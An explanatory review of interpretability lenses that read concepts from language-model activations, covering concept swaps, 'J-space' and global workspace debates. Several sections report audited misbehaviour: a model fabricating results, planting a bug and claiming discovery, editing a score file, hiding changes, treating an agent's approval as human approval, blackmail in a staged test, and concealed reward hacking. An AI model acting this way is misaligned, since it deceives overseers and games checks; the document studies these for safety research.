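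Gurnee and colleagues saw the same thing with the J-lens. Their prompt asks in Chinese for the opposite of 小 (small), and the model answers 大 (big). In the middle layers, the lens lists *big*, *bigger* and *Chinese* alongside the Chinese answer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense thinks in English and keeps a separate record of the language it has to answer in.

In the review of their paper, Nanda worries that English tokens may simply score higher than their equivalents in other languages. Suppose a middle layer represents large size without representing any particular language. If the activation's inner products with the lens vectors of *big* and 大 are 0.8 and 0.5, *big* ranks first even though nothing in the activation is English. One could measure part of this preference by scoring both words on unrelated text.

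Editing the activations doesn't show whether the model works in English either. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions for *big* and *bigger* with those for *long* and *longer*, the Chinese answer changed to 长 (long), but swapping language-free directions for size and length should have the same effect. Wendler and colleagues described a space of concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages, which is a weaker claim than that the model translates into English and back. The readings support the weaker claim. They are good evidence that Chinese and English share some of the processing, but much poorer evidence about what language, if any, that processing is in.

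### Thinking about one thing while writing another

The difference between token lists and output is easiest to see when a model is given two tasks. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. They read the activation at *ook*, a fragment of "crookedly". *Orange* ranked first across a range of layers, and *lemon* sometimes ranked high too. The lists at other layers included *fruit*, *imagine* and *focused*, which seem to describe the instruction. The lists at the last layers included *edly*, the fragment that comes next. The silent calculation whose lists showed *nine* and then *seven* came from the same test, with 3² − 2 as the side task.

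Some of this could be an echo of the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept can put it in the lists almost as strongly as asking the model to think about it, and *orange* is closely associated with "citrus". *Seven* is harder to explain this way, because it isn't in the prompt and the model has to calculate it. An echo is also a weaker explanation for the results of a test in which the model silently counted the characters in each line of a text. After a line of 40 characters, the lists moved from *length* to *forty* and also included 39, 41 and 43, as one would expect from an estimate.

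When a model was told to ignore a concept, the concept still appeared in its token lists. It appeared less often than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than with no instruction, when it almost never appeared. People have similar trouble when they try not to think of a white bear. In a further test, where the model was told to ignore each of 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" reached the top five on 93% of trials and *damn* did on 82%. In the base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither *damn* nor the "fail" words appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

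Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret *damn* as the model noticing its own failure, but their data can't confirm this. The forbidden concept reached the top five on nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures. The words may instead be a response to the instruction itself.

Information can also guide the output without appearing in the lists at all. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage with lines of similar width and varied only the task:

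| Task | Positions with a number in the J-lens's top three | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 0 | Text that breaks lines at about the right width |
| Give the number of characters | 20 | *46* |
| Give the first letter of that number | More than 20 | *F* |

In the first row, the model must have some measure of line width, or it couldn't break lines in the right place. Yet the lists contained numbers only when the task called for a number itself. Results on eleven passages followed the same pattern.

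The speech model PersonaPlex listens and speaks at the same time, and it outputs silence while the user is talking. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to the model's middle layers while a user asked it to explain the "pros and cons" of energy sources. The lists gave *own* and *pro* after "their", and *con* and *cons* after "and". The logit lens is best at showing next-word predictions, and here it showed predictions of the user's words. When a user interrupted PersonaPlex mid-sentence, the middle layers took about 0.6 seconds to return to predicting the user's words, and the model could miss the start of the interruption.

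### Judgements the model keeps to itself

In one test of Claude Opus 4.5, an auditor let the model search for whatever interested it, then returned fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Opus ignored the results and reported interpretability progress that it had made up. The output alone didn't show whether Opus had overlooked the allegations or distrusted them.

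The J-lens lists suggest that the model distrusted the fabricated results. Inside those results, the lists were full of *fake*, *injection*, *fraud* and *poison*, which fits a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through text it retrieves. When the user asked whether the model had seen the results, the lists changed to *transparency*, *honest* and *disclosure*. In a separate example, Sonnet 4.5's lists reflected a bug in code that the model only had to read.

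Gurnee and colleagues found similar words in audits of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release:

| What the model did | Tokens in the J-lens lists |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug, then decided to plant one and present it as a discovery | *panic* at the turning point, then *fake* |
| Edited a score file instead of improving the system it measured | *manipulation*, *realistic* |
| Replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value and didn't mention it | *hiding*, *secret* |
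| Had another agent approve its action and treated this as a human's approval | *fake*, *fraud*, *unsafe* |

In the first case, *fake* appeared before the model had written any word connected with deception. But these are single transcripts picked for what they contain, so they don't show how often *fake* or *secret* appears when a model is doing nothing wrong.

Comparisons between models or between prompts are more informative. In one pair of prompts, a user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, the larger of which is a dangerous dose, and adds that the pain is gone. Partway through that sentence, the finished model's token lists included *safe* for the smaller dose and *unsafe*, *dangerous* and *WARNING* for the larger. The base model's lists included *pain*, *now* and *feels* for both. Both models later gave similar replies, so they differed in when the assessment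 became readable.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lists directly with the output. They first found out which of two outcomes Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the other one. Immediately after this start, *BUT* ranked high in the lists, far more so than in the base model or after a start that matched the model's preference. Yet in 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. When the forced start was a factual error, or the wrong choice for a third person, it argued for the error only 3% of the time. The model could therefore have stated the objection that appeared in the lists, but usually didn't.

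The lists can also contain words that mark a situation as unreal. When Sonnet 4.5 played one of 40 characters, *disclaimer* and *fictional* often ranked high at the start of its turn, though none of the transcripts contained "disclaimer". *Fake* and *fictional* also appeared early in a staged scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an executive. This matters for safety tests because a model may behave better when it takes a scenario for a test. The model never attempted blackmail until Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words, after which it did so in a few runs.

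### Traces of training in test models

Researchers can check a reading more firmly if they planted the secret themselves. In *Towards Eliciting Latent Knowledge from LLMs with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word was in neither the training text nor the prompt, so the models had to infer it from hints. The logit lens could recover the word, but so could methods that only involve questioning the model.

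Gurnee and colleagues used a harder case, a model built by another team. This model believes that the systems scoring its training have certain biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and it exploits these biases while concealing that it does so. At the start of its replies, *reward* and *bias* appeared in the J-lens's top 25 tokens for prompts about banana bread, the model itself and even simple multiplication. Neither word ever appeared for a model without this training, so a chance hit is unlikely. The logit lens showed neither word for the trained model.

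Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know the secret would have had a harder time, because most of the list consisted of ordinary words such as *assistant*, *chat* and *bot*.

Gurnee and colleagues' other test model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They compared four versions of it from different points in training: before any exposure to cheating, after reading documents that describe how to cheat, after practising on coding tasks, and after safety training. They gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts, forced each reply to begin with "I" and read the activation at that word. When the prompt requested a credit-card number checker, the first version's token list included *code*, *request* and *prompt*, while the lists from the other three included words such as *fake*, *secretly*, *trick* and *deliberately*.

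Gurnee and colleagues read these words as a sign of deceptive intent. But the words were already common in the lists from the second version, which had only read about cheating and had not yet been through the practice that made the model cheat. They could therefore reflect either an intention or a strong new association between coding and cheating. The lists would have worked in either case as a warning that something in training had gone wrong, but they are less reliable as evidence of what the model was about to do.

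### Agents that give in to the majority

Some developers let several AI agents debate a question until they agree. An agent that changes its answer may have been persuaded, or it may just be going along with the others. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tried to tell these apart by looking for a premise that no agent states in the debate.

They first took readings at the answer itself, a multiple-choice letter, but these couldn't detect private disagreement. To test this, they ordered agents to report a particular letter regardless of their own answer, so that the two were known to differ. The readout ranked the agent's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases.

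So Ni and Zou turned to questions with a hidden middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. An agent first answers alone. If it says *Madrid*, it has presumably worked out *Spain*. Three scripted agents then insist on *Rome*, and the first agent answers again. Ni and Zou read the activation as the second answer begins and look for *Spain*.

Finding *Spain* in the list would prove little by itself, because any question about a capital could raise the names of countries in general. Ni and Zou therefore pair each question with a control entity. This is the hidden step of another question of the same kind, say *Norway*, and it occurs nowhere in the debate. The score is

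score = share of layers with *Spain* in the top 100 − share of layers with *Norway* in the top 100

If *Spain* is in the top 100 at three of four layers and *Norway* at one, the score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A lens that ranks all countries equally high would score about zero. Ni and Zou fixed the layers in advance so that they couldn't pick flattering ones afterwards. They chose them using questions whose hidden steps didn't recur in the test.

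The table gives the scores of the agents that gave in. The last two columns give the scores when Ni and Zou repeated the experiment with each agent's first answer hidden from it.

| Model | Gave in | J-lens score | Logit-lens score | Gave in, answer hidden | J-lens score, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 73% | 0.29 |
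| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the models, agents that said *Rome* still had *Spain* in their lists well above the control. When the first answer was hidden, this was true of all four models. The agents could therefore work out *Spain* from the question again while giving the majority's answer, rather than just recovering it from an earlier *Madrid*.

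Few people would have noticed this in an ordinary readout, because the score falls to 0.12 for the smaller Qwen model and to zero for the others when the cut-off is ten tokens instead of 100. The J-lens's apparent lead also depends partly on the cut-off. When Ni and Zou compared ranks directly, the logit lens placed the hidden step above the control about as clearly as the J-lens on the larger Qwen model, and slightly more clearly on Gemma.

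This may not count as dissent, because an agent might work out *Spain* simply from reading the question. Ni and Zou have some evidence against this explanation. Agents told to give the wrong answer mostly lost the hidden step, although they could still see the question, so working it out is apparently not automatic. The same result means that a low score isn't a sign of persuasion, because an agent that has been told what to say may not work through the question. The agents that gave in also often had the step behind the majority's answer, *Italy* in this example, in their lists. Ni and Zou therefore claim only that the original premise is still represented, not that the agent believes it.

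Reading these hidden views didn't improve the debates. In a version without scripts, Ni and Zou let three copies of a model argue freely and read each agent's hidden vote from its J-lens ranks. In the first round of debate, the majority stated answer was at least as accurate as the majority hidden vote for every model.

### What a single neuron writes

All the readings so far decode a whole activation, but a lens can also decode a single contribution to it. Each neuron in an MLP has a fixed output vector w, and it adds

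a · w

to the residual stream, where the number a depends on the text. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, multiplied such vectors by the model's output matrix, much as the logit lens does with activations. Many of the resulting lists had a recognisable theme.

Researchers nonetheless largely moved away from single neurons, in part because the same neuron often fires on unrelated texts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that this is less of a problem than it seems, because a neuron can respond to many things but write only one. They read neurons' output vectors with the J-lens. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel author John, and in both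 cases it adds *John*.

An automated description of the texts that make this neuron fire doesn't mention *John*. Reading the top of its output list wouldn't have helped either, because the neuron has this effect when a is negative. It then adds −w, which reverses the sign of every score and so the order of the list. A reader has to know the sign of a to know which end of the list to look at.

In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports their view, but the figure depends on what counts as one concept. The single token *John*, for example, can refer to an evangelist or a piece of software, and the list can't show whether the neuron adds the name itself or something about the evangelist or the software.

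They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is more stability than one might expect from the drift that Belrose and colleagues measured, but both findings can be true because the meaning did not hold in every layer. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

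In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap choose neurons using their J-lens lists and the texts that make them fire. The chosen neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing each neuron before and after a model's further training also helped an auditor find behaviour that the training had hidden.

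## Does the model use the concepts the lists name?

When Gemma-3-4B-it works out the capital of the state containing Dallas, the J-lens lists *Texas* at both *Dallas* and the last word of the prompt. Zahedi and colleagues tested which of these the model needs, which the lists can't show, by replacing *Texas* with *California* at each position in turn. The edit at *Dallas* changed the answer from *Austin* to *Sacramento*, while the edit at the last word only made the model answer *California*.

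A concept can be readable from an activation even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. It may remain in the residual stream after the model has finished using it. Later layers may get the same fact from another position, or from a direction that no lens vector matches. The lens's own matrix may also have supplied the concept, as it possibly did with *Japan* for "sushi". To test whether the model uses a concept, researchers have to change it in the activation, run the rest of the model and see whether the output changes.

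### Removing and swapping concepts

The simplest such change is ablation, which removes the part of an activation h that lies along a concept's lens vector v:

h′ = h − (⟨v, h⟩ / ⟨v, v⟩) v

In the toy model with four tokens, the activation was (2, 1) and the vector for *France* was (0.8, 0.6), which has length one. Their inner product is 2.2, so ablating *France* subtracts 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) and leaves (0.24, −0.32). This reduces the score of *France* to zero, but it also reduces the score of *Paris* from 2 to 0.24, because the two vectors point in similar directions. So when an ablation damages the output, the cause may be the loss of a neighbouring concept.

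A swap is a sharper test because it predicts a particular new answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses this procedure:

1. Find the amounts a and b for which a · v_old + b · v_new comes closest to the activation.
2. Exchange the two amounts.
3. Leave everything else in the activation as it was.

As a formula, this is

h′ = h + (b − a) v_old + (a − b) v_new

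Suppose the toy activation has a third entry, where both vectors are zero, so that h = (2, 1, 5). Its first two entries are 1.67 times the *France* vector plus 0.67 times the *Paris* vector. Swapping these two amounts gives (2.2, 0.4, 5), which leaves the third entry unchanged. *Paris* now scores 2.2 and *France* 2, the reverse of before. A double-strength swap changes the first two entries by twice as much.

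Zahedi and colleagues use a one-way version. It removes the old concept and adds the new one, multiplied by a chosen strength s:

h′ = h − ⟨d_old, h⟩ d_old + s · |⟨d_old, h⟩| · d_new

Here d_old and d_new are the lens vectors scaled to length one. They edit one activation at a time, usually with s = 2 or 4, while Gurnee and colleagues usually edit every position across a band of layers.

### New steps, new answers

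Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. *Spider* appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens lists. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced *spider* with *ant* in the model's activations, the answer changed to 6.

The same method works on plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens lists *fight*, and the model writes a second line ending in "the coming fight". Swapping *fight* for *light* makes the line end in "morning light" instead. The change from "coming" to "morning" matters more than the change of rhyme, because it shows that the model was using the planned ending to choose the words before it.

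In another test, the model was given a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. It then had to repeat its last choice or switch. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only the one that fit the outcome was strongly present in the lists. Swapping the vectors for the two strategies changed the model's answer from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one.

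Gurnee and colleagues tested how often such swaps work on 50 two-step factual questions, replacing each hidden concept with a random one of the same kind. The answer that fits the new concept became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors succeeded substantially less often on all three models. Ablating the J-lens vectors changed the output about twice as much as ablating the other lenses' vectors.

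If *France* is a concept that many parts of the model can use, one swap should change the answers to many different questions. Replacing *France* with *China* changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each kind and 12 pairs of concepts per question. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength.

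Success rates varied widely around that average. At normal strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between number words never worked. Success depended on how closely the original activation aligned with the old concept's lens vector, which makes sense because a swap can only move the part of the activation that lies along that vector. The model may process small numbers in some other way, or represent them along directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words.

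### When a failed swap means little

To tell an unused concept from a badly aligned vector, Zahedi and colleagues copy the whole activation from a second prompt that contains the new word. The copy includes everything the model computed there, whatever its direction. On questions about opposites and English–French translation, J-lens swaps worked at most 1% of the time, while copying worked 80% and 88% of the time, respectively. So the model did use the word at that position, but the lens had the wrong direction for it.

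The J-lens swap worked on 73% of country-capital pairs and 45% of product-maker pairs, compared with 2% and 16% for logit-lens swaps at the same layers. Names may do better because their meanings vary little between contexts. An average over many contexts suits a word like *France* better than *flat*, which has 24 senses in the dictionary database WordNet. Words with more senses did tend to rank lower in the J-lens's list at their own position.

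The best direction also depends on what one wants to change. Zahedi and colleagues tried to make the model output a given word by adding the word's vector at the last position. The logit-lens vector worked for at least 90% of items from layers 6–8 onwards, but the J-lens vector reached that rate only from layers 22–30. This fits how the lenses work, since a logit-lens vector is already in the form the output uses. A J-lens vector represents something that later layers usually turn into the word, and at the last position those layers have little left to compute.

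The same tools explain the two copies of *Texas*. Swapping the state at the city's position made the model answer with the new state's capital for 92% of 40 pairs, about as often as copying the whole activation. At the last position, where *Texas* is also readable, the swap worked for at most 8%. Copying whole activations showed that the city's position determines the answer up to layer 24 and the last position determines it from layer 25, which is when the information moves. By then the model has apparently worked out the capital from the copy at *Dallas*. The *Texas* at the end may be a competing answer, since Gemma names the state in many of its mistakes on these questions.

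For cities outside the US, swapping the country at the city's position changed the answer for 98% of pairs. This makes it less likely that the model uses a memorised link straight from city to capital, as the token lists had suggested. It doesn't rule that out, because a swap at strength 4 may force the model to take a route it doesn't normally use.

### Did the vector bring the answer with it?

A swap might succeed even if the model uses no intermediate step. The vector for *spider* could contain some of the vector for 8, and the vector for *ant* some of the vector for 6. Swapping the animal vectors would then insert the new answer directly.

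Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the animal vectors work by carrying a number. They swapped either the intermediate concepts, such as spider, or the answers, such as 8, over different ranges of layers. If the animal vectors carried a number, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediates took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network, as expected if the model first identifies a spider and then retrieves its number of legs. Swapping 8 for 6 too early has little effect because the model has not yet computed the 8.

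*France* and *Paris* might also share a "Frenchness" direction. *France* could be Frenchness plus a direction for countries, and *Paris* could be Frenchness plus a direction for capital cities. The model could then work out "French" and "capital city" in parallel and add them together, without using France as a step. Swapping *France* for *China* would still change the capital, because it would replace Frenchness with Chineseness. But swapping *Paris* for *Beijing* would make the same replacement, so both swaps should work about equally well at the same layers. The difference in timing therefore also counts against this explanation. However, a median can't rule it out for every question, and the comparison covers only trials in which the swaps succeeded.

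Arithmetic gives an even clearer answer. In the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues swapped in 63 for each of Sonnet 4.5's intermediate results, 21 and 42, in turn:

| Swap | Calculation that remains | Answer that became most likely |
|---|---|---|
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| *doubled* → *tripled* | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The model applied the remaining steps to 63, which gave different answers in the first two rows. Those answers should have been the same if the vector for 63 had itself encoded an answer. A general direction for "numbers like 63" can't explain the difference either. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen in a part of the computation that the lens vectors don't capture.

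Another experiment supports the same conclusion without using a lens to make the edit. In Opus 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took the average difference between activations from sums with different intermediate values and added it at one layer at a time. Changing the 21 altered the answer only at around 71% of the model's depth, and changing the 42 only at around 79%. These are the depths where each number had reached the top of the J-lens lists.

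### J-space and the rest of the activation

To study how much of a model's computation goes through such vectors, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space of a layer. It contains every activation that is a sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, each multiplied by a non-negative number. There are more tokens than dimensions, so without a limit on the number of vectors, almost any activation would qualify. In the toy model with a limit of one vector, J-space consists of four rays from the origin, one per token.

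Any activation then splits into the nearest point in J-space and a remainder. In a typical middle-layer activation, about 25 vectors stand out from chance. They explain little of the variance in the activations, never more than 10% beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. Most of what the model represents is therefore outside J-space.

The most direct test of whether this small part matters used 90 two-step questions. For each hidden concept, such as *China*, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations from prompts that implied it in different ways and asked different things about it. They then subtracted the average over all concepts. This gave a direction for *China* that owed nothing to the J-lens. They split each direction into its J-space part, which typically held 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder, then swapped the parts separately:

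| Part exchanged | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space part of the independent direction | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part had more than twice the effect of the remainder, despite being much smaller. The last row suggests that even the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept into J-space, since its effect almost disappears when they can't do so.

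The 6% probably overstates the importance of the J-space part a little. Holding that part fixed blocks a route, but it also restores the original concept at every layer, which pushes the model towards its old answer. The J-space part was also more likely to matter from the start, because J-lens vectors are defined as the directions that tend to affect the output. Still, that definition doesn't guarantee that a vector that tends to make the model write "China" will also make it look up China's capital.

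The gap was wider when the model only had to name a concept. In a test where it thought of an item, such as a sport, and then named it, swapping J-lens vectors put the new item among the top five outputs in 88% of trials. Using the J-space part of an independent direction did so in 59% of trials, and using the remainder did so in 5%, although Gurnee and colleagues scaled all the changes to the same size.

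### Tasks that don't need the listed concept

A concept can be present and useful for one task but irrelevant to another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, followed by different tasks, and swapped *Spanish* for *French*:

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
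| Give its word for "hello" | *Hola* | *Bonjour* |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Check for a change of language, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

*Spanish* appeared in the lists about equally often for every task. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer that required naming the language or reasoning from it, but had little effect on the last two tasks. However, the swap covered the tokens of the question, so the model may have continued in Spanish because it still had access to the Spanish passage.

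The line-length test, where Sonnet 4.5 either continues a passage or reports its width, avoids this problem because the swap covered every position. Replacing every number in the forties with the matching one in the sixties changed a reported length from 46 to 65 and the first letter of the number from *F* to *S*. The line breaks, unsurprisingly, did not move, since the lists contain no numbers when the model is only continuing the text.

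The same vector can even serve different functions at different depths. In one experiment, a sentence about croissants and the Louvre implied France, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Ablating the *France* vector in the later middle layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Ablating it in the earlier middle layers didn't impair the model's ability to name France, but when the model had to name a different country, it wrongly said "France" about five times as often. The model apparently used the early *France* vector to determine which country to avoid.

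To test a wider range of abilities, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance barely fell on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage. On translation, analogies, summaries and sonnets, it fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

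Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a division between flexible and automatic processing. The label fits many of the results but doesn't predict them well. For example, performance on trivia questions dropped sharply, although recalling a single fact sounds automatic. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't tell in advance which tasks will need J-space. They suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't need it, but this would make the division true by definition.

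### Do private judgements affect behaviour?

Words such as *fake* and *fictional* in the lists are harder to test than *spider*, because they don't imply one correct answer. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated such words in the staged blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, but it also *wrote* that the scenario was a test less often, in 3% of runs instead of 71%. What a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next, so the result doesn't show whether the blackmail came from losing the silent recognition or the written one.

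A training experiment gives better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They tested it without interruptions on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. The model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as *ethical* and *honestly* became more common in its lists. Ablating 176 words of this kind raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score at 0.25. In a second test, which used role-play with hidden deceptive instructions, the ablation reversed only part of the improvement.

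### A global workspace?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. According to the theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that work mostly independently and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to the other processes. A person can then talk about it, reason with it and use it for new purposes.

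Gurnee and colleagues argue that J-space plays a similar role in the middle layers of a language model. Besides the swaps, they point to signs of broadcasting. In those layers, the next MLP amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. A small set of attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, specialises in copying J-space content between positions. When researchers add a vector such as *lightning* to a prompt and ask the model whether it detects an implanted thought, it can often name the word. Switching off 1% of the heads cut the rate of such reports from 54% to 9%, but changed the top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text.

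*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* doesn't claim that the model has the brain's full architecture, and it takes no position on whether the model has experiences. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, and Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) consider both questions in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

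The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, consider the finding a landmark and think J-space makes information available in the way their theory requires. But they looked for "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace, and found no evidence of it in an early draft of the paper. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while later ones settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 simultaneous concepts were too many, since human working memory holds three or four items. In further tests, when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once, and one or two in any single layer. Among other differences, the model lacks a body, lasting memories and the feedback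 loops that sustain activity in the brain.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study consciousness in AI, are more cautious in their part of the commentary. They find strong evidence that some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these form one connected system, with common rules for what enters it and what happens to that content afterwards. The J-lens picks out influential directions, so its vectors could each be influential for separate reasons. If the model has a workspace, J-space is probably only a rough approximation of it, since useful concepts needn't match the vocabulary's tokens.

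The commentators also disagree about what a workspace would mean for consciousness. Butlin and co-authors distinguish access to information from subjective experience. They call the paper the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that interpretability research has found so far, but they remain very uncertain whether such models experience anything. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of experience to disappear once scientists understand conscious information processing in enough detail.

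## What can a list of single tokens not express?

A token list loses information in three ways. Many concepts have no single token in the vocabulary. The list shows which concepts are present but not how they relate. And a person reads only the top few of more than 100,000 tokens. Every lens has these losses, and each also has blind spots of its own.

### Concepts without a token

A single token may be only a fragment of a word, so a reader has to guess the rest, and most fragments fit several words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens lists contained *black* and *ext* when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a staged blackmail scenario. These are presumably the beginnings of "blackmail" and "extortion", but *black* also fits black coffee and black holes. On a question whose hidden step was photosynthesis, the closest token was *phot*, which could also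 begin "photon".

Gong and colleagues measured how well a fragment of a word represents the whole word. They took 500 words that are single tokens in five models and split each in two, such as "airport" into *air* and *port*. For 29–58% of the words, depending on the model, the first fragment's J-lens vector was closer to the whole word's vector than to any of the other 499 words' vectors. Averaging the two fragments' vectors gave 23–67%. An average also ignores order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector.

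The first token of a concept and the prompt are often enough to identify the whole concept. When Gong and colleagues gave the models the correct first token along with the original prompt, the models completed the concept in 89.9% of cases. A person who sees *black* in the readout for a question about trapped light can likewise guess *black hole*. But the guess may come mostly from the prompt, in which case the readout has added little.

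Other concepts are spread over several tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as *prompt* and *injection*, and a reader has to notice that they belong together. Gurnee and colleagues expect some abstract concepts to spread over so many tokens that none of them stands out. Some models also split every number into digits, so their lists could show 42 only as *4* and *2*, which fits 24 equally well. Claude Opus 4.5's lists could show 21 and 42 because both have their own tokens.

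On 126 multi-step questions whose hidden concepts were one to four tokens long, the J-lens recovered longer concepts much less often than shorter ones. Averaging the scores of a concept's tokens didn't help. Swaps also worked less well on multi-token concepts. For example, exchanging the vectors for *tch* and *beeth* didn't make the model treat Tchaikovsky as Beethoven. The six-set comparison of lenses used only single-token concepts, so its pass@k scores cover only the easiest case.

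Concepts are much less likely to have one-token names in some subjects than in others. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) compared emotions with mathematical concepts in two reasoning models based on Qwen. Of 48 emotions, 43 had a one-token name, but only 15 of 136 mathematical concepts did. *Panic* is therefore more likely to appear in a list than a technical idea, regardless of which is more important to the model's computation.

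Even when a concept's name is a single token, that token may not rank high for a text about the concept. For each concept, Gangloff took the average activation on texts about it, subtracted the average over all concepts, and compared the resulting direction with the J-lens vector for the concept's name. For mathematical concepts, the median cosine was 0.02 in one model and 0.01 in the other, close to what unrelated directions would give. For emotions, the average cosines were 0.06 and 0.09. Apparently, a text can be about rings in algebra without raising the score of *ring* much. If *ring* does rank high, the list doesn't show whether it means the algebraic structure or the jewellery.

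### Words without grammar

Even if every concept had its own token, two sentences with opposite meanings could give the same list. In the toy example below, each activation has four entries. The first three hold the amounts of *dog*, *man* and *bite*, and the fourth is 1 if the dog bit the man and −1 if the man bit the dog.

| Token | Lens vector | Score for "The dog bit the man", h = (3, 2.5, 2, 1) | Score for "The man bit the dog", h = (3, 2.5, 2, −1) |
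|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| *man* | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| *bite* | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| *leash* | (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.2) | 1.65 | 1.25 |

The readout is *dog*, *man*, *bite*, *leash* for both sentences. A later layer can use the activation's fourth entry to determine who was bitten, but a person with only the list can't. A real model might also store a concept that a single token can name, such as *victim*, at the position of the bitten party, though this isn't guaranteed. If it did, a grid of readouts would differ between the sentences.

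A list of single tokens can't express binding, which is the information about which concept plays which role. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a readout with *spider*, *legs* and *eight*, which fits both a spider with eight legs and eight spiders with legs. They suspect that models do combine concepts into relations and assign them roles, but that the J-lens can't show this structure because it treats an activation as a loose collection of concepts.

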